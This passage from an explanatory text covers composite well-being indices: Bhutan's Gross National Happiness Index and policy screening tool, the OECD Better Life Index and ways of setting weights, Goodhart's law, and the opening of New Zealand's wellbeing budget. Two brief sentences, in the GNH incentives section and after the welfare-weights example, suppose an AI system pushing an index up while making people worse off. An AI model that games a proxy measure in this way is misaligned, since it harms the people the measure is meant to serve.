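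2. Add the weights of the indicators that the person meets. This gives a score between 0 and 100 per cent.
3. Count the person as happy if the score is at least 66 per cent, and as "not yet happy" otherwise.
4. Find H, the share of people who are not yet happy, and A, the average share of weighted indicators that those people lack.
5. Compute the index as 1 − H × A.

Deki, a hypothetical 45-year-old farmer, illustrates how the scoring works. She never went to school, works ten hours a day and lives a 75-minute walk from a clinic.

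| Domain | Thresholds she meets | Thresholds she misses | Share of domain met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological well-being | Life satisfaction, spirituality, positive emotions | Negative emotions | 0.833 |
| Health | Healthy days, disability, mental health | Self-rated health | 0.900 |
| Time use | Sleep (at least 8 hours) | Work (at most 8 hours) | 0.500 |
| Education | Values | Literacy, schooling (6 years), knowledge | 0.200 |
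| Culture | Weaving, festivals, native language | Etiquette | 0.800 |
| Governance | Political participation, rights | Services, government performance | 0.500 |
| Community | Safety, community, family | Donations | 0.700 |
| Ecology | Urban problems, responsibility, pollution | Wildlife damage | 0.600 |
| Living standards | Assets, housing | Income | 0.667 |

Urban problems do not apply to a villager, so that threshold counts as met. Deki's total is 5.7 of 9 domains, or 63.3 per cent, which makes her "not yet happy", with a shortfall of 36.7 per cent. If she learned to read, she would reach 66.7 per cent and pass. A better opinion of traditional etiquette would bring her only to 65.6 per cent, just short of the cutoff.

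In 2010, 59.1 per cent of Bhutanese aged 15 and over were below the cutoff, and on average they lacked 43.4 per cent of the weighted indicators. The index was therefore

1 − 0.591 × 0.434 = 0.743

Averaging everyone's scores, with each happy person's score set to 1, gives the same number. The 40.9 per cent who were happy contribute 0.409, and the others, who met 56.6 per cent of the weighted indicators on average, contribute 0.591 × 0.566, or about 0.334.

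### Three surveys and what changed between them

*GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) reports results from three surveys that used the same thresholds and weights, apart from adjusting the income threshold for inflation.

| Survey | Respondents | Happy | Average score of the others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7,142 | 40.9% | 56.6% | 0.743 |
| 2015 | 7,153 | 43.4% | 57.0% | 0.756 |
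| 2022 | 11,052 | 48.1% | 57.9% | 0.781 |

The 2022 survey appears to be the latest. An undated Romanian news report, Știrile ProTV's *Țara care folosește indicatorul de Fericire Națională Brută*, still treats it as the most recent, although the researchers plan a survey every three to five years.

Both increases in the index are statistically significant. The recent improvement came from rural areas, where the share of happy people rose from 38.1 per cent in 2015 to 46.4 per cent in 2022, while in towns it fell from 54.6 to 50.5 per cent.

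The domains moved in quite different directions. The published share of people who meet each threshold, combined with the weights, gives an average score for each domain:

| Domain | 2010 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards | 58.0 | 66.1 | 83.0 |
| Education | 46.7 | 48.1 | 55.3 |
| Ecology | 72.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 |
| Health | 83.0 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Governance | 53.1 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
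| Time use | 55.9 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Community | 73.8 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| Psychological well-being | 65.9 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Culture | 59.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| **All nine** | **63.1** | **63.7** | **65.1** |

Living standards rose by 25 points in twelve years. The average of the other eight domains fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8. So the index that Bhutan built to look beyond material progress has gone up mainly because of material progress, with some help from education. (The match is not exact, because the index also depends on which people meet which thresholds.)

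Housing contributed most to the index's rise between 2015 and 2022. The share of people with an adequate roof, toilet and number of rooms rose from 58.1 to 89.0 per cent, which Ura and colleagues attribute partly to a national sanitation drive. A change in the sample may also explain part of the increase. The share of respondents from households of three people or fewer rose from 28 to 54 per cent, and smaller households need fewer rooms.

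Pandemic restrictions probably explain part of the fall in culture. The survey ran from April to July 2022, after two years of restrictions, and the share of people who had attended enough community events in the past year fell by 14.3 percentage points. The share who met the etiquette threshold fell by 12.2 points. Lockdowns are a less likely explanation for that decline, and the share had already fallen sharply between 2010 and 2015. The next survey should show whether attendance has recovered.

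### What the index rewards

A person's gains above a threshold add nothing to the index. Schooling beyond six years doesn't count, and neither does income above about 33,000 ngultrum (roughly $400) a year. The HDI caps income too, but it applies the cap to a national average, so one person's wealth can still offset another's poverty. Bhutan prevents this by applying its thresholds to each person separately. Doing so also shows when the same people lack several things at once, which national averages miss.

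Progress that stops short of a threshold doesn't raise the index either. The threshold for schooling is six years, so a person's first five years add nothing and the sixth brings full credit. A ministry that wanted to raise the index quickly would look for people just below a threshold.

The 66 per cent cutoff adds a much larger jump. Learning to read raises Deki's score by only 3.3 points, but it takes her past the cutoff, and the index treats happy people as if they lacked nothing. Her value in the index therefore rises from 0.633 to 1, a gain eleven times as large as the gain in her score. If a neighbour who meets only 30 per cent of the weighted indicators learns to read, the gain is 0.033, so a ministry that cared only about the index would teach Deki first.

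The neighbour affects the index only through A. Without it, the index would be a headcount of happy people, and officials could ignore anyone with no prospect of reaching the cutoff. Because A is included, the index rises whenever a not-yet-happy person meets another threshold. But A gives no priority to the worst-off. Meeting one more threshold adds the same amount for someone at 10 per cent as for someone at 50 per cent, and the bonus for passing the cutoff goes to people already near it.

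The index does not measure how far people are above the cutoff. Someone who meets 90 per cent of the weighted indicators could fall to 66 per cent without changing it. The index therefore gives officials no reason to improve that person's life further, or to protect it until it gets close to the cutoff.

Bhutan's results show no sign that the government has exploited these incentives. The share of the population that the designers call unhappy, meaning those who score below 50 per cent, fell from 10.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.4 per cent in 2022. The incentives would matter more if someone or some AI system pursued the index harder than Bhutan's ministries do.

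### Moving the thresholds

Deki misses the services threshold because her clinic is more than an hour's walk away. If the limit were 90 minutes, she would meet it, score 67.8 per cent and count as happy, even though her walk would be no shorter.

The cutoff matters even more. In the first version of the index, from 2008, people had to meet the thresholds for all 72 indicators to count as happy, and nobody in Bhutan did. Ura and colleagues then chose a cutoff of 66 per cent because not every indicator suits every life, survey answers contain errors, and people should be free to flourish without meeting some of the thresholds. They rejected 50 per cent partly because it would have left only about a tenth of the population as the focus of policy. This is a sensible way to design a policy tool, but it has nothing to do with how much a person needs to be happy.

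The same answers from 2022 give very different headlines under the three cutoffs that the researchers report:

| Cutoff | People counted as happy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.6% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| 66% | 48.1% | 0.781 |
| 77% | 9.5% | 0.65 to 0.67 |

The top and bottom index values are given as ranges because the published group sizes and averages only limit what they could be. The direction of change is more robust than the level, because the share of people past each of the three cutoffs grew between 2010 and 2022.

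Broad comparisons between districts are also fairly stable when the cutoff changes. Using the 2010 data, Ura and colleagues raised the cutoff from six domains to seven, eight and nine. Exact rankings shifted a good deal, but when they sorted the 20 districts into four bands, only Punakha and Thimphu changed band. Changing the weights had a larger effect. Thimphu, which contains the capital, fell from the top band to the bottom when psychological well-being, culture and community together got half the total weight instead of a third.

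### Screening policies before they pass

The index measures existing conditions. Bhutan uses a separate screening tool to score proposed policies against a list of GNH concerns before decisions are made. The Gross National Happiness Commission, the planning body that ran the tool, set out a four-point scale for each indicator: 1 if the policy would do harm, 2 if its effect is unknown, 3 if it would make no appreciable difference, and 4 if it would help. For example, a policy that would raise the population's stress levels gets 1 on the stress indicator. Reviewers who choose 1 or 2 also suggest ways to reduce any harm.

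The Centre for Bhutan Studies' *GNH Screening Tool* has 26 indicators, each scored up to 4, with 3 meaning no effect. A policy with no effect on anything would therefore score 78 out of 104, and the Gross National Happiness Commission required a higher score to pass. Both the Commission and the ministry concerned did the scoring. The Commission recommended a varied group of at least 10 to 15 evaluators, who are to justify their scores where relevant.

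For example, a draft policy on renewable energy passed both times it was scored, with 86.46 points from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and 83.40 from the Gross National Happiness Commission. Yet the Commission listed five indicators on which both groups had scored it below neutral: equity, corruption, equality before the courts, gender equality and stress. In the ministry's scores, which the Commission published, seven of the 26 averages were below 3, and the lowest was 2.40.

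The tool adds up the scores, so enough good marks elsewhere can make up for harm to equity, however serious. The index restricts such trade-offs, and at least prevents one person's surplus from making up for another's shortfall. If the tool had required a minimum score for each indicator, the ministry would have had to revise the policy before it could pass. Instead, the Commission only noted that the five weak areas needed improvement.

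There is little evidence that the tool changed decisions. The Bhutanese, a newspaper, quotes an unnamed source who said that the Cabinet had never overturned a policy that went through the Commission. The source was praising the thoroughness of the process, which also included consultation and long discussion. But according to the Centre for Public Impact, the Commission's members included the prime minister, the cabinet secretary and the secretaries of the ministries. It is hardly surprising that the Cabinet agreed to policies its head and senior officials had already approved.

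GNH has probably had more effect as a general argument than through its scoring. Bhutan applied to join the World Trade Organization in 1999, but the talks then slowed. *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (The Diplomat, 2024) reports that prominent opponents feared the organisation's rules would not fit the country's happiness index, while supporters pointed to the gains from freer trade. By early 2024 the government was pursuing membership again. The delay shows that GNH can influence a dispute among officials, but not that a screening score decided anything.

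The government dissolved the Commission in 2022. BBS, the national broadcaster, reported that Prime Minister Lotay Tshering wanted to give other agencies more responsibility, and that the Commission's divisions went to the Cabinet and the Finance Ministry. At least one policy suffered. BBS's *National Policy for Persons with Disabilities to be harmonised* (2024) reports that nobody was sure how to implement the disability policy once the Commission, its custodian, was gone. The screening tool seems to have survived, since Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process* reports that professors advised continuing to refine it. The state has not dropped the idea behind the tool, and plans to host a global summit on happiness in March 2027, according to Business Bhutan's *Bhutan to Host Global Summit of Happiness in 2027*.

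### Objections to the index

Critics object that the index prescribes how people should live. To meet the spirituality threshold, people have to pray or meditate often enough and take karma into account. Other indicators cover attendance at community events, knowledge of local legends and festivals, traditional crafts, and Driglam Namzha, the official code of dress and conduct. Ura and colleagues reply that nobody has to meet every threshold to count as happy, so atheists who don't pray or meditate still could.

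The reply works, but a secular Bhutanese who ignores all five of these indicators uses up more than two-fifths of the permitted shortfall before illness, overwork or poverty is counted. Together the five carry about 15 per cent of the total weight, and a person can lack at most 34 per cent and still count as happy.

Another problem with the etiquette indicator is that people meet its threshold only if they consider Driglam Namzha important and also say that its practice has been getting stronger. Someone who observes the code faithfully but thinks other people are abandoning it will fail. The designers had discarded other questions for asking about trends in Bhutan rather than the respondent's own life.

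A more serious objection is that the surveys cover only people living in Bhutan, so nothing that happened to the country's Nepali-speaking refugees can lower the index. In the late 1980s the government made the Driglam Namzha dress code compulsory in public, took Nepali out of schools, and applied a strict citizenship law. By the early 1990s around 100,000 people, most of them Nepali speakers from the south, had fled or been forced out. Bhutan News Network's *Mitra Subedi Elected to Kentucky State House, Increasing Bhutanese-American Representation* (2026) reports that one of them, Mitra Subedi, spent part of his childhood in a refugee camp in Nepal and won a seat in Kentucky's House of Representatives in November 2026.

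Defenders can point out that the index is fairer to the Nepali speakers who stayed. Literacy in Nepali counts as much as literacy in Dzongkha, the national language, and the native-language indicator accepts any mother tongue. Hindus, many of whom belong to this minority, made up 12 per cent of respondents in 2022. Results in the southern districts were mixed that year, with Dagana among the best in the country and Samtse among the worst.

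The GNH Index gives little weight to discrimination. One indicator asks people whether they have seven basic rights, including freedom from discrimination, and it accounts for 1.1 per cent of the total score. Lacking all seven would lower a person's score by 1.1 points, compared with 5.6 points for sleeping seven hours instead of eight. The main published results are by district, sex, age, marital status and occupation, so they do not directly compare ethnic groups.

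Some people doubt the index altogether because many young and educated Bhutanese have left since the borders reopened in 2022, mostly for Australia, even though happiness in Bhutan is rising. The index can't be used to settle the matter, because emigrants leave the population that it measures. Suppose 5 per cent of the adults counted in 2022 moved abroad and life stayed the same for everyone who remained. If the emigrants were all typical not-yet-happy people, the index would rise from 0.781 to about 0.792, which is roughly three years' progress at the recent pace. If they had all been happy, it would fall to about 0.770.

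Emigration for higher pay counts against the thresholds as a description of what people want. Defenders might reply, coherently, that these emigrants are choosing more than enough, which the index deliberately ignores. The income threshold of roughly $400 a year is low even in Bhutan, where GDP per head is about $3,400. The government seems to have noticed the demand for more. According to Ura and colleagues, its plan for the years after 2024 puts economic growth first and aims to make Bhutan a high-income country within a decade.

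Bhutan also does poorly when people rate their own lives. The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by where people place themselves on a ladder from 0 to 10, put it 95th of 156 countries in 2019. The usual reply is that the two rankings measure different things, and the weights support this, since life satisfaction makes up only 3.7 per cent of the GNH Index. The low ranking contradicts the popular image of Bhutan as the happiest country on earth, but it does not show that the index is wrong.

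But the same reply makes the index's labels hard to defend. In 2022, 81.5 per cent of people met the threshold for life satisfaction, while only 45.0 per cent both met it and counted as happy. The index therefore classed more than a third of Bhutanese adults as not yet happy even though they were satisfied with their lives by the survey's own standard.

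## Choosing indicators and setting their weights: the OECD Better Life Index and its alternatives

Choosing indicators is already a way of setting weights, because anything left out has a weight of zero. This choice tends to get less scrutiny than the percentages assigned afterwards. Bhutan publishes the weight of each of its 33 indicators, so anyone can object that life satisfaction deserves more than 3.7 per cent, but nobody publishes a list of what the designers left out.

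### What the data leave out

Designers usually have to choose indicators from data that somebody has already collected for everyone they want to compare. In *A Birdseye View of Well-being*, Alkire and Kovesdi (2020) tried out a version of Bhutan's index for Britain, starting from the ten domains that the British statistical office uses. Their method counts how many things the same person lacks, so all the answers had to come from one survey, and they had trouble covering environmental conditions, employment, safety and group membership.

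In the trial index, 44 per cent of the population had a satisfactory level of well-being. The share was 53 per cent among white people and 27 per cent among people who identified as Black. Alkire and Kovesdi ask readers to treat these results as a demonstration of the method. The gap could well be larger or smaller in an index that covered safety and employment properly.

International indices have a further problem because they need a value for every indicator in every country. If a country doesn't collect a figure, the designers must drop the country, drop the indicator or estimate the figure. The OECD's Better Life Index uses estimates based on other indicators that correlate with the missing one. Balestra, Boarini and Tosetto (2018), in *What matters the most to people?*, put the share of estimated values below 7 per cent. That share is small, but these estimates assume that the country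 follows the usual pattern, so they can't reveal a country that does unusually badly.

### Counting one thing twice

Designers can also include too many indicators. Suppose they add expected years of schooling as a third indicator to the index that compares Arvel and Brenna, and each country has the same normalised value on it as on average schooling. With equal weights on all three indicators, education makes up two-thirds of the index. Arvel's value falls from 0.650 to 0.600 and Brenna's rises from 0.625 to 0.667. Brenna takes the lead, although the new indicator adds no information about either country.

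The usual remedy is to average the indicators within each dimension first, as UNDP and the OECD do. The number of education indicators then has no effect on the weight of education. But this works only if the designers notice which indicators belong together, and some indicators overlap with those in other dimensions. The Better Life Index, for example, includes life satisfaction alongside health, income and jobs. People presumably consider the other three when they rate their lives, so any weight on life satisfaction is partly extra weight on those three, in unknown proportions.

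A high correlation between two indicators doesn't prove that they overlap in this way. People in richer countries mostly live longer, so adding life expectancy to an index of income changes few places in the ranking, and a statistician who wanted a short list might drop it as redundant. But an indicator that adds little to a ranking can still be worth including in a target. People want long lives for their own sake, and the correlation only describes how countries have developed so far. A government that pursued income alone could break that correlation, much as British banks broke the link between broad money and spending.

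### An index without an official ranking

The Better Life Index covers 11 topics: housing, income, jobs, community, education, environment, civic engagement, health, life satisfaction, safety and work-life balance. The original website showed each country as a flower with a petal for each topic. A petal was longer if the country did better on that topic and wider if the user gave the topic more weight. Countries with higher total scores had taller stems.

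Users set the weights by rating each topic from 0 to 5, and the website divided each rating by the sum of all the ratings. The OECD's *What's the Better Life Index?* gives the example of a user who rates health and education 5 and everything else 3. Health and education each get a weight of 5/37, or 13.5 per cent, and each of the other topics gets 8.1 per cent. The index is the weighted arithmetic mean of the topic scores. The OECD says it is up to the user which country is number one.

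Because users set the weights, the OECD does not have to defend a set of its own. Balestra and colleagues explain that the OECD's main well-being report uses a dashboard partly because the information needed to combine the indicators properly is missing, and partly because any method of combining them would be controversial. But the OECD still chose the index's topics, indicators, normalisation and aggregation rule. It acknowledges that the index omits religion and having children, which may matter to some users. The index also omits the natural and social resources on which future well-being depends, so users who care about the state of the forests in fifty years cannot give them any weight.

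The ratings have a subtler weakness. As with Arvel and Brenna, the trade-off rates depend on each indicator's minimum and maximum as well as its weight. Someone who rates health as "very important" does not see those limits, and so cannot know how much of anything else the index counts as equal to a year of life. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes the similar criticism that letting people choose the weights still leaves hidden trade-offs in the formula.

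The OECD still publishes the index, and the updated version is part of the Well-being Data Monitor, a website with three dashboards and more than 80 indicators (OECD, 2025). The index now uses 24 headline indicators, and the OECD estimates about 8 per cent of the data. It warns that different versions of the index are not comparable. Some of the groupings are debatable. For example, the topic of work and job quality averages the employment rate, the gender wage gap and long working hours with equal weights, and users cannot change those weights.

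Ratings now run from 0 to 10, and every topic starts at 5. On the old website every topic started at 1. As a result, a user who raises one topic to the maximum and changes nothing else now gives it 10/60, or 17 per cent, of the weight, down from 5/15, or 33 per cent.

### What users chose

By December 2017 the website had received more than eight million visits, and users had shared about 130,000 sets of weights. Balestra and colleagues found that users in OECD countries gave the most weight to health, followed by life satisfaction, education and work-life balance. These users gave noticeably less weight to safety, the environment, housing, jobs, income, community and civic engagement.

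But the differences were small. Equal weights would give each topic 9.1 per cent. Among the roughly 4,100 users who also completed a longer questionnaire, education averaged about 10.0 per cent and income about 8.3 per cent. Averaging may explain some of this closeness, because opposing preferences cancel out. The design probably contributes too, because users can rate health highly without rating anything else lower.

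These weights do not reliably show what the public wants. Women made up 41 per cent of the users, and people aged 55 or over only about a tenth. One person could also submit several sets of weights. Balestra and colleagues assume that most users were highly educated, because they had found a statistical website and taken an interest in it. In the longer questionnaire, university graduates gave education 0.85 percentage points more weight than other users did, and income 0.55 points less.

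That bias is probably too small to reverse the order of the two topics. If graduates were 80 per cent of these users but 40 per cent of the population, correcting for this difference would shrink the gap between education and income from 1.7 points to about 1.1. Other biases could be larger, since people who like such websites may differ from other people in ways that no questionnaire recorded.

Men gave income about 0.6 points more weight than women did, and older users gave more weight to health and civic engagement. But in the 2014 responses, gender, age, region and the country's own results together explained only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the weights. Most of the disagreement was between people of the same sex and age in the same part of the world, so a government could not remove much of it by calculating separate weights for men and women or for young and old.

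Balestra and colleagues found that for nine of the 11 topics, the more satisfied individuals were with a topic, the more weight they gave it. Some national results suggest instead that people give more weight to what they lack. Australian users consistently put work-life balance first, and according to the OECD's *All work and no play*, about 14 per cent of Australian employees worked very long hours, one of the highest rates in the OECD. But users in Japan rated safety highly although the country had one of the lowest homicide rates. Perhaps individuals are more satisfied with the topics they weight highly because they work hardest at what they value, or perhaps they come to value what they have. The responses don't show which, and a designer might want to respect the first kind of preference more than the second.

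### How far the ranking moves

When a user moves weight to one topic and keeps the other ten equal, a country's index changes by

change in weight × (score on that topic − average score on the other ten)

If a country scores 0.4 higher on safety than on everything else, its overall score rises by about 0.10 when safety's weight increases from 9 to 33 per cent, and by 0.03 when it increases from 9 to 17 per cent. The overall scores of countries with even results hardly change. Whether a gain of 0.03 changes the ranking depends on how close the countries' overall scores are.

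The OECD says its index is robust to various methodological assumptions. Kasparian and Rolland (2012) tested the weights more thoroughly in *OECD's "Better Life Index": can any country be well ranked?*, using the first edition of the index. They found that 16 countries could each rank first under some set of weights, but only Australia, Canada and Sweden did so under a substantial share of all possible sets. Most pairs of countries kept the same order whatever the weights.

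This stability arises largely because countries that do well on income also tend to do well on health, jobs and safety, so shifting weight among these topics changes little. The weights matter more when a government uses the index as a target, because it can raise its scores on some topics at the expense of others.

### Equal weights, statistics and experts

Most designers don't hand the choice to the public, and many give every dimension the same weight. How much each aspect of well-being counts then depends on how the designers divided it into dimensions. The HDI, Bhutan's index and the Better Life Index with its default ratings all weight their dimensions equally. Yet income makes up a third of the HDI and an eleventh of the Better Life Index, while income, assets and housing together make up a ninth of Bhutan's index. A designer who splits health into physical and mental health doubles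 its weight relative to each of the other dimensions, without appearing to judge its importance.

Some statisticians try to derive weights from the data using principal component analysis. They put all the indicators on a common scale, then compute the weighted combination that varies most from country to country. Indicators that move together get large weights because they reinforce one another in the total. Suppose an index has two schooling indicators with a correlation of 0.9, and a health indicator with a correlation of 0.3 to each of them. The weights, scaled to add up to 100 per cent, are 39 per cent for each schooling indicator and 22 per cent for health. Equal weights would already count schooling twice, giving it 67 per cent of the total, and this method raises its share to 78 per cent.

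The method gives the most weight to whatever distinguishes countries most, but there is little reason to believe that this is what matters most. If air pollution were equally severe in every country, the indicator would not vary and would get no weight. An indicator that tends to fall as the others rise can even get a negative weight. This could happen to leisure where people work longer for higher incomes, and the index would then rise when people had less free time.

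Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that suit it best. It adapts data envelopment analysis, a technique for measuring the efficiency of organisations. For each country, a computer finds the weights that bring its score closest to the best score any country gets with those same weights. Arvel would put all its weight on health and Brenna all its weight on education, and both would get full marks. The method assumes that a country's strengths reflect its priorities, but a country that values education may still have failing schools.

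The leniency of the benefit-of-the-doubt method is useful in one respect, since a country that does badly even with its own best weights cannot blame the weights. If the method were used to set a target, though, a government could neglect its weakest dimension entirely and improve what it already does well. Designers can prevent this by requiring a minimum weight on each dimension, say 20 per cent, but they then have to justify that figure. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* also notes that there is no particular reason for the resulting weights to match what people want.

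Expert panels make the judgement openly. Typically each member divides 100 points among the dimensions, and the organiser averages the answers. Experts may know which indicators are reliable, as the designers of Bhutan's index did when they gave opinion questions lighter weights, but they don't know as well how much a stranger would give up for better health. The result also depends on who picks the panel, since doctors and economists would probably produce different averages.

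Members of the public can divide the points instead. Balestra and colleagues describe an online survey in which readers of three Italian newspapers divided 100 million euros among 11 dimensions of well-being. Health got the most, followed by education and training, and by work-life balance. A fixed budget forces people to make trade-offs, which the Better Life Index does not. But their answers mix how much something matters to them with how well they think public spending can improve it. People may give more to hospitals than to friendship, for example, because they think money helps hospitals more.

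### Choosing between imaginary lives

Economists have a cleaner way to ask, which is to describe two situations that differ in a few respects and have people say which they would choose. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues developed this into a method for weighting a whole well-being index.

They model the index on GDP. Statisticians can add up apples and haircuts because market prices show roughly what an extra unit of each is worth to buyers. Health and friendship have no prices, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate marginal utilities, meaning how much a small improvement in each aspect of life adds to a person's welfare. The weights play the part of prices and people's own ratings of their lives play the part of quantities:

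well-being index = sum of (marginal utility of each aspect × its level)

Only the ratios between the weights mean anything, since doubling all of them changes nothing but the unit.

To reduce the risk of leaving something out, the researchers compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. The list has 113 aspects of a person's own life, such as health, and 23 aspects of society, such as equality of opportunity. They broke religion down into 15 aspects that non-religious people might value too, including having people around who share one's beliefs. They also included a few broad aspects, such as how much people like their lives, in case one of these could replace the whole index.

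More than 4,600 Americans took part online. Each respondent saw 30 scenarios, and the main analysis uses 16 of them. In 11 of these, respondents imagined a personal decision between two options whose effects would last four years. A table listed two, three, four or six aspects and showed which option would be slightly, somewhat or much higher on each, with everything else staying about equal. The other five scenarios were votes on a national policy that would affect everybody.

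A computer randomly chose the aspects and the sizes of the differences between the options. When the number of aspects was even, half favoured each option. The researchers could then estimate how much each aspect influenced people's choices. For example, respondents might split evenly between being slightly higher on health and much higher on social status. If "much higher" is three times as big a step as "slightly higher", health has three times the weight of status.

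Happiness, life satisfaction and health were among the aspects with the largest weights in personal decisions. Several aspects that surveys seldom cover had weights at least as large:

- the well-being and happiness of one's family, and the quality of relationships within it
- financial and physical security, and security about life and the future in general
- being a moral person and having a meaningful life
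- freedom of choice, and the resources to make use of it

Social status ranked very low. In the policy votes, people also gave large weights to political rights, the morality of others and compassion toward the poor and others who struggle. Most of the main results held across demographic groups and political orientations.

These results count against any index that relies on one or two survey questions, but they are weaker evidence for a particular set of weights. The respondents were diverse but not representative of Americans, and the main estimates pool all of them, which Benjamin and colleagues advise governments not to do. The choices were also hypothetical, so people may have ranked morality high and status low because they would like to have those priorities. The researchers concede that such bias surely exists, but argue that considered preferences may be a better basis for policy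 than the ones people act on. That position is reasonable, but it is an ethical judgment that the survey cannot test.

People may also have no settled preferences about such unfamiliar choices and may work out an answer on the spot, so the wording and order of the questions can affect their answers. The ratings are also hard to compare. Two people with equally good health may rate it 60 and 80 because they use the scale differently, and the same person may use it differently ten years later. Researchers are testing calibration questions to correct for this.

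The weights also hold only near people's present circumstances, where Benjamin and colleagues think respondents judge best. For larger changes, they show that a fall in the index still means the person is worse off, provided that people prefer balanced lives to lopsided ones, but a rise could leave the person better or worse off.

Weights that are correct at one point can mislead after a large change. Suppose a person's welfare equals health multiplied by family life, each scored out of 100, and both scores are now 50. An extra point of either adds the same welfare, so the two get equal weights, and the index, which is the plain sum of the scores, is 100. If health then rises to 95 and family life falls to 15, the index rises to 110 but welfare falls from 2,500 to 1,425. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want governments to repeat the survey regularly, just as statistical offices keep collecting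 new prices. An AI system that moved people far from where they started before anyone re-estimated the weights could do harm while its index rose.

### When a misweighted measure becomes a target

Miles Kimball, who co-wrote the paper, has used weights to explain one way Goodhart's law works. The argument appears in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, a post on his blog, Supply Side Liberal. He wrote the argument with Benjamin, Heffetz and Kristen Cooper for a response to economists who want governments to pursue well-being, but it was left out of the published version.

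Kimball and his colleagues consider a single question about life satisfaction, which people answer by implicitly weighing the different parts of their lives. Suppose the answers give the future less weight than people would choose to give it. This may do no harm while the government pursues other goals, because good times usually improve both the present and the prospects for the future. But a government that tries to maximise life satisfaction on a limited budget will look for whatever raises the answers most per pound, and it may spend too little on education. The present and the prospects for the future then no longer improve together, and life satisfaction becomes a worse guide to welfare than before.

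Suppose, for example, that people value present and future well-being equally, but the measure gives the present 80 per cent of the weight and the future 20 per cent.

| Change | Present | Future | Measure (80/20) | What people value (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth improves both | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Money moves from schools to current spending | +10 | −15 | +5 | −2.5 |

As long as changes resemble the first row, the measure is perfect, and a study of past data would reveal no flaw. In the second row, the measure rises while people become worse off by their own standards, even though nobody has falsified a figure or misunderstood the goal.

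The argument also applies to a composite index with dozens of indicators. If the weights are not proportional to how much people value each indicator, some conceivable change will raise the index and make people worse off. Omitting an indicator is the extreme case, because its weight is then zero and even a tiny gain elsewhere raises the index, however large the loss in what was omitted. Including every indicator that matters avoids this extreme, but the weights can still be wrong.

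The damage depends on how wrong the weights are. With weights of 80 for present well-being and 20 for future well-being, the measure rises when a policy adds one unit now and removes up to four later, although people would accept a loss of only one. Policies that remove between one and four units therefore improve the score even though people would reject the exchange. With weights of 55 and 45, the limit falls to 1.22 units, so far fewer policies would be wrongly scored as improvements. Better weights therefore help even when they are imperfect, unless somebody searches systematically for the policies that are still scored wrongly.

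Kimball and his colleagues also offer some evidence that life satisfaction gives the wrong weights to different aspects of well-being. In an earlier study of hypothetical choices, people were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect that it would make them happier or more satisfied. Kimball and his colleagues infer that questions about happiness and satisfaction undervalue what money buys. A defender of life satisfaction could instead conclude that people chase money out of habit and that their answers about satisfaction are the better guide. The study shows that choices and expected satisfaction differ, but it doesn't settle which should set the weights.

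### Ranking countries without agreeing on weights

Disputes about weights keep returning to whether an index should follow people's choices and, if so, whose. Surveys can't settle either question, though they can show what people choose and expose factual mistakes, such as giving income a large weight because of an exaggerated belief about its effect on health. Benjamin and colleagues found that people weighted aspects of well-being somewhat differently in personal decisions than in public votes, and another survey couldn't show which weights a national index should use. Surveys also leave out children, foreigners and people not yet born.

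One response is to use each person's own weights. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* illustrates this with two people. The first has an income of €50,000 and a health score of 70 out of 100, and the second has €40,000 and perfect health. If the first would give up €1,000 for each extra point of health, that person's situation is as good as having €20,000 and perfect health, so the second person is better off. Economists call the €20,000 the first person's equivalent income. If the first would give up only €200 a point, their equivalent income is €44,000, and they are better off than the second.

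This method lets people disagree about health without anyone settling the matter for them. However, it requires a survey of every group's preferences, and someone still has to choose the reference point. Perfect health seems an obvious choice, but there is no equally obvious one for working hours or lifespan.

A simpler approach is to accept a range of weights and report only the rankings that hold across the whole range. Suppose we add two more invented countries, Calder and Dorran, to Arvel and Brenna, and everyone agrees that health should get between 30 and 60 per cent of the weight and education the rest.

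| | Health | Education | Index, health at 30% | Index, health at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Arvel | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.590 | 0.680 |
| Brenna | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| Dorran | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

An arithmetic mean changes linearly with the weight, so a country that leads another at both ends of the range leads it everywhere in between. Calder comes first and Dorran last at every weight. Arvel and Brenna swap places within the range, so ranking one above the other would be misleading. With more dimensions, checking the extreme weights is still enough, but there are more combinations to check.

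The same test works for policies. A reform in Arvel that raised its education value by 0.04 and lowered its health value by 0.02 would raise the index at every weight in the range. If it lowered the health value by 0.03 instead, the index would fall when health had 60 per cent of the weight, so the test would be inconclusive.

But the range of weights has to be sensible, and percentages are a poor way to judge whether it is. With the original goalposts, the first reform would add about eight months of schooling and take away nearly ten months of life. A health weight of 30 per cent makes a year of schooling worth 5.8 years of life, and a weight of 60 per cent makes it worth 1.7, though both weights sound moderate. A panel that thought a year of schooling was worth at most one year of life would have to give health a weight of at least 71 per cent. Arvel would then overtake Calder, whose lead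 had looked secure.

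## Using well-being indicators in government decisions: New Zealand's wellbeing budget and the case for dashboards

A government that cannot agree on how to weight its well-being indicators can publish them separately and let ministers weigh them case by case. New Zealand took this approach further than most countries. Its Treasury built a large dashboard, the government presented a wellbeing budget in 2019, and from 2020 the law required finance ministers to explain how well-being had guided their spending. Parliament repealed that requirement in 2026.

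### Two frameworks and no total score

The Treasury's Living Standards Framework dates from 2011. The OECD's *New Zealand's Living Standards Framework* describes it as a tool to help Treasury analysts consider the wider sources of well-being, and the trade-offs between policy options, when they write advice.

In 2018, the New Zealand Treasury released a public dashboard based on its Living Standards Framework. *Treasury releases Living Standards Framework Dashboard* describes indicators in 12 domains of present well-being, including health, housing, safety and social connections. Other indicators cover four "capitals" (natural, human, social, and financial and physical), the stocks on which future well-being depends.

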